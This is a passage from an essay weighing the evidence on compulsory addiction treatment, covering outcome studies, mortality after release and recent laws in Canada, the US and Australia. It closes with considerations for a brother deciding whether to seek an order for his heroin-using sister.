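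The most informative study followed 2,095 American veterans through residential programmes. Courts had ordered some into treatment, others were in trouble with the law but had come voluntarily, and the rest had no legal trouble. The table gives the percentage of each group in remission from drug use.

| Time after treatment | Ordered into treatment | Legal trouble, came voluntarily | No legal trouble |
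|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 61.0% | 48.1% | 43.8% |
| Five years | 45.4% | 49.8% | 46.4% |

The veterans under court orders had less severe problems to begin with, and after five years the groups no longer differed significantly. The first row alone is therefore not enough reason for judges to order more people into treatment.

Other results were worse. In Taiwan, prisoners who went through a compulsory programme were more likely to use drugs and reoffend after release than prisoners who had served their time before the programme began. In China, 98% of 615 heroin users relapsed within a year, and relapse rates did not differ significantly between those who had been through compulsory detoxification, voluntary detoxification or a labour camp. The Chinese figures are evidence against detoxification without further treatment at least as much as against compulsion.

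Many of these programmes offered poor treatment. The Taiwanese one included physical labour and religious meditation, and some Chinese centres taught "moral and legal education". These methods probably wouldn't help voluntary patients recover either. Better compulsory programmes might work, but nobody has tested them, so a government can't use their results to justify detaining people.

Later reviews cover more studies and reach similar conclusions. *Effectiveness of involuntary treatment for individuals with substance use disorders* (Bahji, Leger and colleagues, 2023) found 42 studies with 354,420 participants. Only seven of those comparing involuntary with voluntary treatment favoured involuntary treatment, mostly because people stayed in treatment longer, and only one found a reduction in drug use. *Use and regulation of involuntary substance use treatment for adults* reports that people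 under orders were two to ten times as likely to complete treatment, but did no better than voluntary patients on drug use and relapse. Longer stays and higher completion rates are to be expected when people can't leave.

Some of the evidence on involuntary treatment is positive. An Australian review for the Sax Institute linked it to some beneficial outcomes, though the 13 publications it covered were of low or moderate quality. *Mandatory treatment for methamphetamine use in Australia* suggests that early gains under the New South Wales programme may have come from its extra doctors, nurses and follow-up care. If so, the state could offer the same care on a voluntary basis and see how many people accept it before detaining anyone.

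Coerced treatment has a better record than punishment. *Effectiveness of substance use disorder treatment as an alternative to imprisonment* found that sentencing people to treatment in Sweden led to less crime and fewer drug-related health problems than prison or than probation without treatment. In *Mandated Drug Treatment in the Criminal Legal System*, Saloner (2026) gives a qualified defence of ordering treatment instead of jail for minor offences that stem from addiction. In *Rethinking Mandated Drug Treatment*, the addiction doctors Holland and O'Donnell (2026) reply that Saloner's evidence compares treatment with prison, which itself makes addiction worse. They think voluntary care is the proper comparison. They also fear that judges who can order treatment will use it on people who would never have gone to jail.

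Both comparisons are useful, but for different decisions. A judge who will otherwise send someone to prison needs to know whether compelled treatment is better than prison, while a legislature deciding what to build needs to know whether it is better than a voluntary clinic. Nobody is about to imprison Dana, so the second comparison is the relevant one for her.

### Deaths after release

The loss of tolerance that makes relapse after withdrawal dangerous also affects people leaving drug-free institutions. Scarpa, Grahn and Lundgren (2023), in *Compulsory care of individuals with severe substance use disorders*, mention an earlier Swedish study in which the risk of death was highest in the two weeks after people left compulsory care. *Admissions to publicly-funded residential treatment for opioid use disorder* found that 1 in 71 people leaving residential treatment in Ontario had an opioid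 overdose within a month. The rate was higher among people ordered to attend and among those discharged early.

Scarpa and colleagues asked whether compulsory care itself raises or lowers the risk of death. They linked the records of 25,125 Swedish adults whom social workers had assessed for drink or drug problems, and followed them for an average of about seven years. The longer people spent in compulsory care, the more likely they were to die from causes related to alcohol or drugs.

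This doesn't show that the care killed them. Swedish courts order it for people whose drinking or drug use endangers them or others, and these people tend to have more severe addictions and less stable lives than voluntary patients. The researchers adjusted for such differences and also compared people with similar scores, but the scores came from the first assessment. If a man was coping fairly well when he was assessed in 2008 but was close to death when a court detained him in 2013, the adjustment would treat him as still coping fairly well.

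The Swedish system also gives reason to doubt that detention does much good. A person can spend up to six months in a locked institution, usually without medical or psychological therapy for the addiction. She only has to stay sober until she is released.

*Mortality during and after specialist alcohol and other drug treatment* reported seven deaths in 82 person-years among people in New South Wales who had left involuntary treatment for alcohol problems, or 8.6 deaths per 100 people a year. The rate after voluntary residential rehabilitation was 0.6. With only seven deaths, the true rate after involuntary treatment could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 18. Involuntary treatment is also meant for people already in serious danger, so they would probably have died at a higher rate whatever anyone did.

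These studies give us reason to doubt that detention saves lives overall. They give much stronger reason to think that the weeks after release are dangerous, because people who entered treatment willingly also face that risk.

### The law in late 2026

Governments are widening compulsory care anyway. Alberta's Compassionate Intervention Act lets relatives, guardians, health professionals and police request an assessment order for someone whose addiction has made them a danger to themselves or others. The Act describes this as a last resort. *Stronger protections for Albertans in care* (Government of Alberta, 2026), a 4 November news release, proposes changes to the application and hearing process and announces that the system will start in spring 2027. Saskatchewan passed a similar law in spring 2026. *Sask. delays involuntary addiction treatment rollout to 2027* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that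 the province has postponed the start until early 2027 because the regulations and the committee that will hear cases aren't ready.

British Columbia has relied more on its existing Mental Health Act, and in 2025 it opened secure beds for people with both a severe mental disorder and an addiction. The province had tried compulsory treatment for heroin addiction before, under a 1978 law. According to *Addiction, Competence and Coercion*, that law ran into trouble partly because it could have separated a mother who depended on methadone from her family for six months.

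By early 2026, 37 US states and the District of Columbia had laws allowing involuntary treatment for addiction, according to Collins in *What Decades of Research Reveal About Involuntary Substance Use Treatment*. Most had passed or broadened these laws in the previous ten years. Collins also describes a planned Utah site for up to 1,300 homeless people, whom officials would offer a choice between an abstinence-based shelter and jail. One of the older laws, Section 35 in Massachusetts, has since 1986 allowed courts to temporarily commit people whose drug or alcohol use puts them or others at risk.

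The effects of the American laws are unclear. Cochran, Chindavong and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of civil commitment laws for substance use disorder*, found no difference in opioid deaths between states with and without such laws from 2010 to 2019, and more deaths in states with them in 2020 and 2021. States with worse epidemics may be more likely to pass these laws, and some states that have them hardly use them. *What's Old Is New Again in Addiction Treatment* cites a 2015 study in which only seven of the twenty states using commitment could consistently report how often they used it.

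In 2010 the Australian state of Victoria adopted a more cautious model, which allowed detention for at most 14 days. A person could be detained only if addiction had left her unable to make decisions about her drug use, detention was urgently needed to save her life or prevent serious damage to her health, and nothing less restrictive would work. The stated aim is to give her time to recover the ability to decide. Doctors there reported that about 40% of patients stayed abstinent, though without a comparison group we can't tell how many would have done so anyway.

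### What a brother can do with this

American law recognises two state powers that Leo doesn't have. *Harm Reduction as an Alternative to Mandated Treatment* discusses them as police power, which is the power to protect the public, and *parens patriae*, the power to look after people who can't look after themselves. Kopelman points out that doctors are private citizens too, and can't restrain competent patients just because they dislike the patients' decisions.

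A state can also justify compulsion by its benefits to other people. *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?* answers Mill's objection partly in this way, because methadone reduces reoffending and courts already restrict offenders' liberty for that purpose. This argument gives nobody a reason to compel Dana if her only crime is possession. If she had been burgling houses, a judge could consider the argument, but it still wouldn't entitle her brother to lock her in a bedroom until she was well.

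But Leo can ask the state to act. In Alberta he will be able to request an assessment order, and in Massachusetts a blood relative can already petition the court. By signing the form he would be trying to prevent Dana's drug use, even though someone else would detain her. He should therefore want the evidence that Kopelman asks for, which he'd find most easily in an emergency, such as repeated overdoses that leave her too confused to understand what is happening. His belief that she would be happier without heroin is much too weak a reason. He should also consider that she may stop answering his calls, and then he couldn't help her after her release.

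Before Leo signs, he could find out whether the institution offers methadone or only confinement, and whether Dana could continue the medication after leaving. In Ontario, fewer than a third of people treated for opioid addiction in residential programmes received such medication immediately after discharge. If Dana does go in, willingly or not, Leo can meet her the day she comes out, warn her that her old dose could now kill her, and make sure she doesn't spend the first two weeks alone.
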